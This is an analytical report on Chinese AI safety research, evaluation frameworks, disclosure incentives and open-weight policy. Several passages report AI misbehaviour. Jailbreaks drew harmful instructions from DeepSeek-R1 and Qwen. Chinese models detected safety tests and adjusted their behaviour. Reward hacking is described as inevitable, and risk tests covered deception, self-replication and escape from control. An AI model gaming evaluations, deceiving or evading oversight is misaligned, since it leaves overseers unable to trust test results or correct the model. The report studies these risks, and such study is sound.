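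Companies occasionally publish unflattering safety results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" deals with the problem. If this system runs separately from the model, it would protect users of DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights would have to add their own filter.

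### Pledges, staged releases and safety teams

The best-known promise by Chinese companies is a voluntary safety pledge that 17 of them signed in December 2024. The public can rely only on what a signatory publishes to judge whether it is keeping the pledge.

A joint pledge is also less specific than a company's own safety policy, which typically states which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post written after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, claims that none of the leading Chinese companies had published such a policy. The post also says that DeepSeek had documented no safety tests before it released V3.2's weights. It argues that safety policies would fit the Chinese government's stated goals and that the government already has the means to require them.

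Several companies took more practical steps in 2026. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reported in August that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In a staged release, a developer might give selected testers access first, then offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights last. If testers find a serious problem before then, the developer can still fix or withhold the model. This is especially valuable for an open-weight developer, because publishing the weights is the one step it can't reverse.

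The same newsletter describes a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by Z.ai. If the amount is right, it is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of what Western donors give to AI safety in a year. It would also greatly change Chinese interpretability research, which was scarce as recently as 2024. Published findings will be better evidence than the budget of how seriously Z.ai takes the work.

Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Kimi had curbed cyber offence and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Colville also reported that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing. The department could make a real difference if it can delay a launch, but it will probably have much less effect if it can only advise product teams. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, can reliably enforce limits on cyber offence only on its own servers.

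SemiAnalysis would not count any of these measures unless the company also published a test result. But a staged release may prevent more harm than publishing a refusal score, so the 3.6% figure is a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how cautious they are.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Outside testers have published tests of the dangerous capabilities that developers themselves rarely report on. The most detailed plan for such tests in China is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. The accompanying tests cover seven kinds of risk:

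- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks unacceptable risk. If a model is below the yellow line, it is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it normally with continued monitoring. If it is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

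A new model that can copy itself to another machine under favourable conditions may cross the yellow line for self-replication. The developer might then restrict the model's permissions and test it again before releasing the weights. If the model could copy itself reliably in realistic conditions and resist removal, it could cross the red line, and better filters would no longer be enough.

In the 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception. No model reached the yellow zone for cyber offence. That result is out of date because agents have become much more capable since.

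*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's February update to the tests, adds a test for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It also examines whether agents become less safe as they expand their own memory and tools, and whether a model can replicate itself when computing resources are limited. The researchers monitored the agent OpenClaw as it interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks.

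AI45Lab, the project's website, recommends repeating the evaluations periodically and keeping a record of each version. That would let researchers see whether a new model is closer to a threshold than the last one. The main weakness is that the thresholds are not binding. The laboratory would also usually test open weights after they are published, when deployment can no longer be fully suspended.

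### The Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which regularly tests models from several countries. It covers cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each area, the platform combines how capable a model is of something dangerous with how safely it behaves into a single Risk Index, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high index.

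Combining capability and safety scores into one index makes sense, because a model that knows a lot about dangerous chemicals is less of a problem if it reliably refuses to help misuse them. But the index can rise even as safeguards improve, if capabilities grow faster, so readers need to see both scores separately to understand a change in it.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported how much the highest index reached by any model had risen over one year:

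| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures describe the riskiest model so far, and one unusually risky release could account for most of a rise. They don't show that the average model became 50% more likely to escape control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had a consistently low index, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber offence and then declined. The decline is encouraging because it suggests that Chinese developers can reduce a measured risk within a few model generations.

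In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This matches the strengths and gaps of Chinese research. But Concordia AI also tests American models, so the trend alone isn't evidence of a specifically Chinese weakness.

In August 2026, a month after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is far larger than those in the table. A new version can change scores even when the models stay the same, so without scores for the same models on both versions, it would be unwise to assume that all of the rise reflects a sudden increase in danger.

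Another reason for caution about any test of loss of control is that models may detect that they are being tested. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could do this, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none of this ability a few months earlier and were now not far below the level of American ones. In its reasoning during one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

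A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Tests of misuse are less exposed to this problem, because a question about dangerous chemicals looks much the same in a test as it does from a real user. Tests of loss of control are more exposed, because they often depend on an invented story, such as a company planning to shut the model down. Good results on these tests are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they were a year ago, and the real trend could be worse than the stagnation Concordia AI measured.

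### Assessments by CAICT and foreign governments

CAICT has better access to companies than most outside testers because it works with a Chinese AI industry alliance to recruit participants. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models on coding tasks: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

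In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks, Jeffrey Ding thought CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. He later withdrew his criticism that it had narrowed to testing for hallucination, because he had missed its coding assessments. CAICT's 2026 tests are broader still, and include AI smartphones, agents and the platforms companies use to develop models. CAICT planned to run them in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results.

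CAICT doesn't name the models in most of the results it reports, which makes the results less useful. For example, it found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. That could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so readers can't tell how serious the problem is without the starting rate. Customers also can't avoid the model if they don't know which one it is. A joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group was more informative. It found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of a named model, DeepSeek-R1.

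Foreign governments have tested at least one Chinese model. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the latest American frontier models, according to *United States vs China*, a market commentary (Heffernan, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about how much harm K3 could do in a cyberattack, but it isn't evidence of good safeguards, because a less capable model can still comply with harmful requests.

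## How the field is likely to develop by 2030

Published safety tests of Chinese models are still rare, but Concordia AI reported that the number of frontier safety papers published each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. A projection to 2030 can start from that growth, though it is weak evidence on its own.

### Carrying the growth rate forward

A rise of 60% multiplies output by 1.6 in ten months. At the same pace, the factor for a full year would be

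$$1.6^{12/10} \approx 1.76$$

which is growth of about 76% a year. Output would double every 10 × ln 2 / ln 1.6 months, or about every 15 months. There are 56 months between April 2026 and the end of 2030, so the total growth over that time would be

$$1.6^{56/10} \approx 13.9$$

or about fourteenfold. Chinese researchers were producing 50 to 60 papers a month in mid-2026, so by the end of 2030 they would be producing roughly 700 to 830.

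That would be 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year. The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026) includes an analysis of more than 5,000 papers accepted by ICLR, one of the world's leading AI conferences. Chinese frontier safety research alone would produce about one and a half to two times as many papers as the whole conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory now writes about a tenth of China's frontier safety papers. To keep that share, it would have to write 70 to 83 a month, more than the whole country writes today.

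The projection is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose researchers published 35 papers in June 2025 and 56 in April 2026, a rise of 60%. Five fewer papers in April would make the projected rise by 2030 eightfold, and five more would make it 22-fold. A conference deadline could easily move five papers from one month to another.

Growth has already slowed. The average number of papers a month rose by about 136% within a year, from 11 to 26, but more recently yearly growth was 76%. If it keeps shrinking in the same proportion, to about 42%, then 24% and so on, output at the end of 2030 will be only a little over twice what it was in 2026. Some slowing is normal in a field that started from almost nothing. Three extra papers a month were a 50% increase when the total was six, but they are about 5% now.

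Some of the growth may not be in safety research. Concordia AI counts papers on large models, and ordinary security research increasingly involves such models. A paper on stealing passwords from a website wouldn't count, but one on tricking an AI agent into revealing the same passwords probably would. Chinese AI research as a whole is also large. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most to ICLR 2026, those in mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total, according to The Star. If all Chinese AI research doubles, the number of safety papers can double without safety becoming more important to Chinese researchers.

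Shortages of reviewers, researchers and computing power will also limit growth. Concordia AI counts preprints, so a shortage of reviewers would reduce the number of papers that are reviewed but not the number it counts. At three reviews each, 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year would need 24,000 to 30,000 reviews.

Chinese safety teams may struggle to hire. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, writes that DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that leading Chinese developers pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Few researchers are returning from abroad. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian's figures cover AI research in general, but safety teams hire from the same pool.

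The shortage of computing power may ease sooner. Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, expects more clusters of Chinese chips to be available by the end of 2026. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will be able to make chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028.

For the end of 2030, a three- to sixfold rise, to between 150 and 360 papers a month, seems a more reasonable guess than a fourteenfold one. It would take average growth of about 27% to 47% a year. The estimate is a judgement and depends on what is causing the growth.

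### What will cause the growth

New standards for AI agents are the most predictable cause of change in the field. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that China released seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. The standards committee TC260 has proposed eight more on agent safety, and a mandatory standard is being drafted. Each safety standard needs test methods, test data and a way for companies to show that they comply.

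Until about 2028, this should produce a lot of papers on permissions, hidden instructions and the misuse of tools. Many will come from the institutions that help write the standards, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The effect will probably fade afterwards, because once a test is fixed, companies have more reason to pass it than to study what it misses.

More capable Chinese models will probably change the subjects of research more than the number of papers. In July 2026 ASPI mentioned estimates that a Chinese developer could be as little as four months from a model like Anthropic's Mythos. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently been months behind American ones, so well before 2030 Chinese researchers will have domestic models with the abilities that worry American researchers today.

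They could then look for new problems in their own models instead of repeating foreign studies. Developers would probably write more of the papers, because they are the first to see failures in training. This has already begun with reward hacking. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* quotes a June paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If the team is right, developers will need research on containing such behaviour for as long as they train agents this way.

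Most of the growth will stay in universities and state-backed institutions because of where the funding comes from. According to ChinaTalk, the government would be unlikely to let large amounts of foreign money reach Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks. The amount of research would then rise with official budgets, mostly on subjects officials have already named.

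Automated research is the hardest cause of change to predict. Chinese teams already use language models to label data and judge answers, as Alibaba did for Qwen3Guard. An agent that can run a benchmark on twenty models and write up the results could multiply the number of papers without adding much knowledge. Automation would help most with benchmarks, attacks and filters, where a program can score the result.

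Automation also uses computing power in place of people. Computing power is scarce in China, so large developers and Shanghai AI Laboratory would benefit more than university groups. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) says that Chinese companies are working on AI that improves AI but believe that runaway progress is still a long way off. If they are wrong, output could rise even faster than the fourteenfold projection. But models' capabilities would also grow faster, so more papers wouldn't necessarily mean that safety was catching up.

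### Growth led by the state, centred on evaluation

Most likely, the state will keep setting the agenda and most new work will go into evaluations. Officials need tests to enforce standards, and state-backed institutions have the money and staff to build them. Companies seem content to wait. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish safety policies, but the Chinese ones never published theirs. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution guesses that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping.

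If the field follows this course, TC260 will issue its agent standards roughly on time, and CAICT will test for more risks each year. Researchers will also test models more continuously. At WAIC in July 2026, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a single process that tests a model's abilities, safety and use of tools throughout its development.

The best reason not to expect much from this course is that Chinese institutions have launched tests and then neglected them. When Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI checked on three benchmarks in 2025, he found that "follow-through is lacking", with CAICT's the main exception. An old benchmark is of little use for testing a new model, because the questions may have been in the model's training data. Researchers could therefore publish hundreds of evaluations without showing whether this year's models are safer than last year's, which would make the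 growth in papers much less valuable.

### A turn to loss of control

A serious incident involving a Chinese model, or a large jump in what Chinese models can do, could shift the field's research towards loss-of-control risks. According to The Korea Times, if agents are inherently riskier, worrying behaviour will probably appear eventually, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models and its industry is investing much more in agents.

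Chinese institutions have changed direction quickly before. Officials issued warnings and researchers published many papers within months of the agent OpenClaw becoming popular. The government has also been willing to slow companies down. Labenz says it held back Chinese chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards.

Researchers could build on existing work. Labenz lists Chinese papers on self-replication (December 2024), models that behave differently during tests (May 2025), and deception (October 2025). He also saw a talk at an event around WAIC on confining dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which a developer could then switch off or remove.

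An early sign would be CAICT raising the priority of loss of control, which it ranked medium to low in late 2025. Another would be a Chinese developer publishing its own tests for loss of control.

However, an incident might lead to secrecy instead of research, since companies don't have to report incidents publicly. Kendra Schaefer argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would "shut the door" after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened. University researchers couldn't study a failure that was kept from them, but safety research might still grow inside a few trusted institutions that publish little of it.

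This problem is smaller if the cause is a jump in capability, because researchers can study a new ability in any model with published weights. In that case, the obstacle is a lack of interest. Graylin found in July 2026 that loss of control was still largely absent from developers' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. A gradual shift therefore seems more likely than a sudden one, unless an incident occurs that is too serious to hide.

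### More compliance testing, little independent work

The third possibility is that compliance testing expands while independent research stays tiny. Current funding patterns already point this way. Signs of this would be more firms selling help with official filings, few new nonprofits, and safety PhDs leaving the field.

A safety hub that opened at Tsinghua University's College of AI in July 2026 is the best evidence against this course. Labenz, who attended the launch, reports that its five-member board includes a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. The hub plans to host foreign researchers and pay for its own students to visit similar hubs abroad. Its organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz took it to be philanthropic. If so, Chinese donors may be starting to fund safety research, or foreign donors may have found an acceptable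 way to fund it in China.

One hub inside a university isn't an independent sector, and its researchers may still have to satisfy the university. Independent work could easily stagnate while state-led research grows, which seems more likely than either happening alone. A count of papers wouldn't show this, because the total could triple while there were still only a handful of groups free to pursue an unpopular idea.

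### Whether the concern is rhetoric or the institutions will last

Observers disagree about how much of the recent change will last. Triolo, who is among the most confident that it will, writes that the debate over whether China needs dedicated safety institutions has "largely been settled", and that the remaining questions are how to divide the work and keep tests up to date. Labenz expects the number of papers to keep growing.

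Lingua Sinica was far more sceptical in December 2025. Its researchers at the China Media Project took about five minutes to get instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek-R1. A simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before also worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The researchers concluded that regulations and promises had not made Chinese models safer.

Others fall in between. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that CnAISDA could be a "kernel of important things to come" but had so far done little of substance. They would see a larger role for it inside China as stronger evidence of official concern. They also planned to judge companies on whether those companies kept their promises. A reader commented under their article that DeepSeek and other companies had already reported in July 2025 on how they were carrying out their domestic pledge. Chan sees "some,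 limited signs" that the government is taking large-scale threats more seriously, including in cybersecurity.

These views can be reconciled because Triolo is writing about institutions and Lingua Sinica about safeguards, and institutions can last for years without making models much harder to misuse. Labenz himself says that Chinese safeguards were still weaker than the best American ones in July 2026, though he adds that much of the gap would disappear if the comparison left out OpenAI and Anthropic. On this evidence, Chinese safety institutions will probably survive to 2030, but it is less certain that companies will use the institutions' work.

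### Signs to check in 2027 and 2028

Several of these disagreements should become easier to settle over the next two years.

| When | What to check | Position in 2025–26 | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Concordia AI's monthly paper count for that spring | 50–60 | 88–106 fits growth of 76% a year; 71–85 fits slowing growth |
| End of 2027 | The mandatory standard on agents | In drafting | Tests for resisting shutdown would favour a turn to loss of control |
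| End of 2027 | CAICT's yearly assessments | Most results don't name the model | Named results on loss of control would make its tests much more useful |
| Mid-2028 | TC260's agent safety standards | Six planned within one to two years | Four or more would support growth led by the state |
| Mid-2028 | The paper count for that spring | 50–60 | 155–185 fits growth of 76% a year; 88–106 fits slowing growth |
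| Mid-2028 | The Tsinghua hub's visitors, papers and funders | Just opened | New donors would count against the stagnation of independent work |
| End of 2028 | CnAISDA's staff, budget and testing | None of its own | Its own tests would suggest a larger domestic role |

The 2027 paper count probably won't show whether growth is steady or slowing, because the ranges predicted for the two cases almost touch and the starting figure is approximate. The 2028 count will be far more informative, because if growth keeps slowing, researchers will only then reach the output that steady growth would have brought in 2027. Comparing the number of safety papers with the number of all Chinese papers at ICLR in both years would also show whether safety research is growing faster than other Chinese research there or only at the same rate.

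The best baseline for companies is the SemiAnalysis review in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A repeat should count only models released after 15 September 2026, because the hundreds of older ones would hide any improvement. If by the end of 2028 no major Chinese developer has yet published tests of a flagship model for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, Lingua Sinica's doubts will look well founded, however many papers researchers have written.

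## Why Chinese researchers, companies and officials publish safety work or hold it back

In late 2026 Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of frontier risks for one of its own models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the tests appeared in an 81-page system card, a document that describes a model and its risks, for Tencent's Hy4 model. If the tests cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, Tencent has filled the gap that SemiAnalysis found in October. Chinese rules don't require companies to publish such tests, so Tencent presumably expected to benefit from doing so. Professors and ministries have different reasons for publishing safety work or holding it back.

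### Academic careers reward papers in English

University researchers usually have no product to protect, and publishing helps their careers because universities consider acceptances and citations when they hire and promote. The leading machine-learning conferences, such as ICLR, take papers in English and send them to reviewers in many countries. An accepted paper reaches the people most likely to cite it. A paper in Chinese would reach officials and companies in China, but few foreign researchers who study deception or interpretability would come across it.

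The job market strengthens this incentive. China has few posts for safety specialists, so a doctoral student may have to apply to a developer's general research team or to a foreign university. Either employer can check an English paper with public code, but not an internal report to a Chinese regulator. Company researchers have a similar motive, because open releases can help them gain credibility in the international field, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

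According to Meinhardt and colleagues, a government plan for spreading AI through the economy encourages academic organisations to consider open-source contributions as well as publications when they assess performance. This could encourage researchers to maintain safety benchmarks, which often fall out of date because researchers can publish a paper when they release one but get very little credit for updating it.

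Peer review sometimes leads companies to publish safety results that they did not publish at a product's launch. DeepSeek published a technical report on its R1 model two days after launch, and a later, peer-reviewed report included 12 pages on safety. By then, anyone could already have downloaded the model's weights.

Academic incentives still don't get all safety work published. Conferences favour new findings, so a team may struggle to publish evidence that a popular safeguard fails on Qwen if someone has already shown that it fails on Llama. A professor who tests an unreleased model probably needs the developer's permission to publish.

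### Why open weights have paid

Giving a model away may cost a company less than it seems to. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts low training costs first among five possible explanations for China's open releases. The releases have at least been widely adopted. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. According to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by January 2026, and outside developers had built 113,000 variants of them. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, because one person can download a model many times and never use it.

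Companies earn money from the adoption of their models in several ways. Alibaba sells cloud computing to developers who start with a free Qwen model and later need more capacity. Moonshot charges customers for API access to a model on its own servers. Its licence for Kimi K3 also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since the release. Foreign customers are especially important because Chinese customers pay little for text models. Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the growth engine for Chinese developers.

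Those customers have to trust a Chinese supplier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai product director, said that a Chinese company that isn't open won't get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API". With open weights, an American business can run the model on its own machines and send no data to China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Li's remarks as evidence that companies have their own reasons for openness.

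Open releases also attract investors and recruits, which matters to start-ups that can't match American salaries. They help companies cope with the chip shortage too. Tech Policy Press points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. Once the weights are public, other businesses can run the model for some of those users.

Companies are still divided internally over whether to release their models openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue.

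### Whether safety work pays in the same way

A free guard model such as Qwen3Guard brings some of the same benefits. Alibaba earns no API fees from it, but it removes one reason for a foreign bank or hospital to avoid Qwen.

Trust is the main thing a company can gain from publishing safety test results such as refusal scores, since other companies don't build products on them. Good results could increase trust more than open weights, which give customers control over their data but don't show that the model is safe.

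There are signs that this kind of trust is becoming more valuable. Besides Tencent's system card, Thorbecke mentions that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links Alibaba's latest security measures to a series of incidents that raised worries about open-weight models. When several rivals launch models at about the same time, a company may find it awkward to be the only one with nothing to report on safety. But the pattern is only a few months old, and some of these steps are safeguards that give other developers nothing to use.

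Disclosure also takes staff time and computing power that a small company would rather use for its next model, and it can be embarrassing. An outside evaluation found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety, and The Next Web put that contrast in its headline. Z.ai would have gained little by publishing the same finding itself, beyond some credit for honesty.

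Companies face legal risks at home and abroad. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese commerce officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. If they did so, an engineer might be unsure whether describing a training method in detail would count as a leak. In the United States, according to Sharma, the government was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If a Chinese developer reported that its model had helped with a cyberattack, the report would be useful evidence for such measures.

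Finally, a detailed account of what went wrong in training tells competitors which mistakes to avoid, and they get the lesson for free.

### A rule for when a company publishes

These motives fit into a simple rule. Let *G* be what the company gains in adoption and reputation, which can be negative. Let *B* be the total value of the reduction in common risk, and *s* the share of it that the company itself enjoys. Let *L* be the advantage it hands to rivals, and *C* the cost of compliance, including legal checks and whatever the Ministry of Commerce's new export rules require. The company publishes when

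$$G + sB > L + C$$

In this example, the numbers are invented. A company has a new guard model and a test result showing that its flagship model helps with cyberattacks far more often than its rivals' models do. Publishing either one would cut common risk by the equivalent of 200 million yuan, and the company would get 5% of that benefit, or 10 million yuan.

| Invented values | Guard model | Damaging test result |
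|---|---|---|
| Gain in adoption and reputation (*G*) | 30 | −20 |
| Own share of the lower common risk (*sB*) | 10 | 10 |
| Advantage handed to rivals (*L*) | 8 | 10 |
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | 4 | 5 |
| Balance for the company | +28 | −25 |

The company publishes its guard model but withholds the bad result, although publishing either would do the same amount of good. It does this almost entirely for the sake of its reputation, because a guard model makes its developer look competent and a bad result drives customers away.

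The rule also explains why companies provide too little of what protects everyone. Publishing the bad result would produce 200 in benefit and 35 in harm. The company would bear all of the harm but receive only 10 of the benefit, and the other 190 would go to others.

The same problem can stop a company from developing a method at all. Suppose a way to keep safety training from wearing off would cost 50 to develop and bring 200 in common benefit, but win its developer no extra customers. A company with a 5% share of that benefit would spend 50 to gain 10, so it wouldn't start. Twenty such companies could each pay 2.5 and gain 10, but each would do better still if only the other nineteen paid.

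Open weights give a company more reason to publish bad results, because outsiders can run the tests themselves. Suppose the company would lose a total of 60 if someone else published a bad result first, but would still gain 10 from the lower common risk. Staying silent would then mean a net loss of 50 if an outsider found the problem and no loss otherwise, while publishing would mean a certain loss of 25. The company should publish if it thinks discovery is more than 50% likely. Chinese developers publish few safety results, so they don't seem to think discovery is that likely. They may doubt that outsiders will look, or that customers will care.

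### Xi's speech and what "open source and openness" promises

A government has more reason than any single company to pay for common protection, because it has to deal with the losses of a whole country. The Chinese government also decides how much its companies may give away. Xi Jinping set out the official position on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four main points:

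1. Countries should encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that AI drives economic development.
2. AI must remain secure and under human control, which requires laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Countries shouldn't stretch the idea of national security to put their own security above that of others.
3. AI should respect the diversity of civilisations.
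4. Countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI, with an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries.

In this list, openness falls under development, while control is a separate point. Xi did not promise that Chinese companies would release their best models, and he did not mention publishing safety research. Near the end, he called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control".

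Observers disagree about what the slogan commits China to. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium called the renewed commitment notable, given recent doubts about whether Chinese companies could sustain it. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, sees the commitment as a long-term promise to share know-how, infrastructure and resources, and thinks it hardly matters whether future models have open weights.

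ASPI notes that the state news agency Xinhua applied the phrase to the architecture of AI chips in March 2026, and thinks the same breadth leaves room to withhold frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* quotes a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily that stretches the term even further, describing Chinese modernisation itself as "open-source".

Tech Policy Press argues that the speech shows Chinese leaders insisting on both development and security without having yet decided how to balance them for open models. This reading fits the full text best, because the speech gives openness and control equal weight and doesn't specify what should happen when they conflict. Other state bodies are already adding conditions. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the planning ministry tied open-source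 sharing to compliance systems, and a standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

If Loke is right, the promise covers safety methods, since they are a kind of know-how, but if ASPI is right, it covers them only when officials find it convenient to share them.

### The diplomatic value of AI as a public good

Xi also said China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". He offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and promised to enable 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. WAICO, the intergovernmental organisation founded in Shanghai the day before, gives China a channel for such offers.

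Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily stop others from using it. Published weights and safety methods fit this definition well, but places in training programs do not, because a place given to one official is no longer available to another.

Offering such goods lets China contrast itself with American export controls and closed models. It may also spread Chinese rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, calls this "using technology to carry rules" and argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the standards that come with them. A benchmark would spread standards more directly than a model, because it specifies what counts as a good answer. This gives officials a reason to promote Chinese evaluations abroad, and foreign governments a reason to read an evaluation's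 questions before adopting it.

Sharma argues that China's leverage comes from future model releases. A country can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it depends on Chinese developers for better ones. Guard models could create a similar dependence, because they need updates as attackers find ways around them. A training technique creates much less dependence, since foreign researchers can improve it themselves.

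Officials have little diplomatic reason to publish bad news. Tech Policy Press warns that if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China could face recriminations like those over COVID-19. A government that presents AI as a gift will probably share a guard model much more readily than an accident report.

### Whether openness will outlast China's position as a follower

Loke traces China's openness to the American technology restrictions that began in 2018, and expects the openness to last because it serves goals at home and abroad. Cheung and Wang describe two benefits of openness that don't depend on China being behind. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to published models, and government, financial and military users can run those models offline without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. But a developer could give chipmakers and ministries the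 weights privately, so these benefits don't strictly require publication.

The commercial argument for lasting openness is that free models create a large community of users and developers. Thorbecke acknowledged in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* (April 2026) that openness doesn't pay for training, but thought that China could lose more by giving it up.

Others think openness suits companies that are behind, because a company with the second-best model can't charge much for it and loses little by giving it away. The risks also seem smaller. Tech Policy Press puts the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so officials may expect Americans to run into new dangers first. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use such large models dangerously and the United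 States already has stronger ones. These arguments would not apply to a Chinese model that led the world.

Alibaba's record offers a partial test:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed, with smaller open versions promised |

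The latest release, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, fits the follower theory. Alibaba claimed that the model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, and kept it closed. Qwen3.8-Max fits less well. Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* reported that Alibaba trailed only Anthropic's Claude models on one leaderboard, yet the company released the model's weights. Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3, which had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

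Revenue explains Alibaba's choices about opening its models better than its distance from the frontier does. Jordamøn reports that the company wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and unlike a start-up, it has the infrastructure to serve many customers itself. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that Alibaba's closed releases were a business decision. Even when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, it sought a share of the revenue from other businesses that hosted the model.

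Politics may also have influenced the decision, since Alibaba announced the open release two days after Xi's speech. Lawfare argues that dependence on scarce resources gives Chinese companies a reason to align with government priorities. But four months later, Alibaba kept its next flagship model closed.

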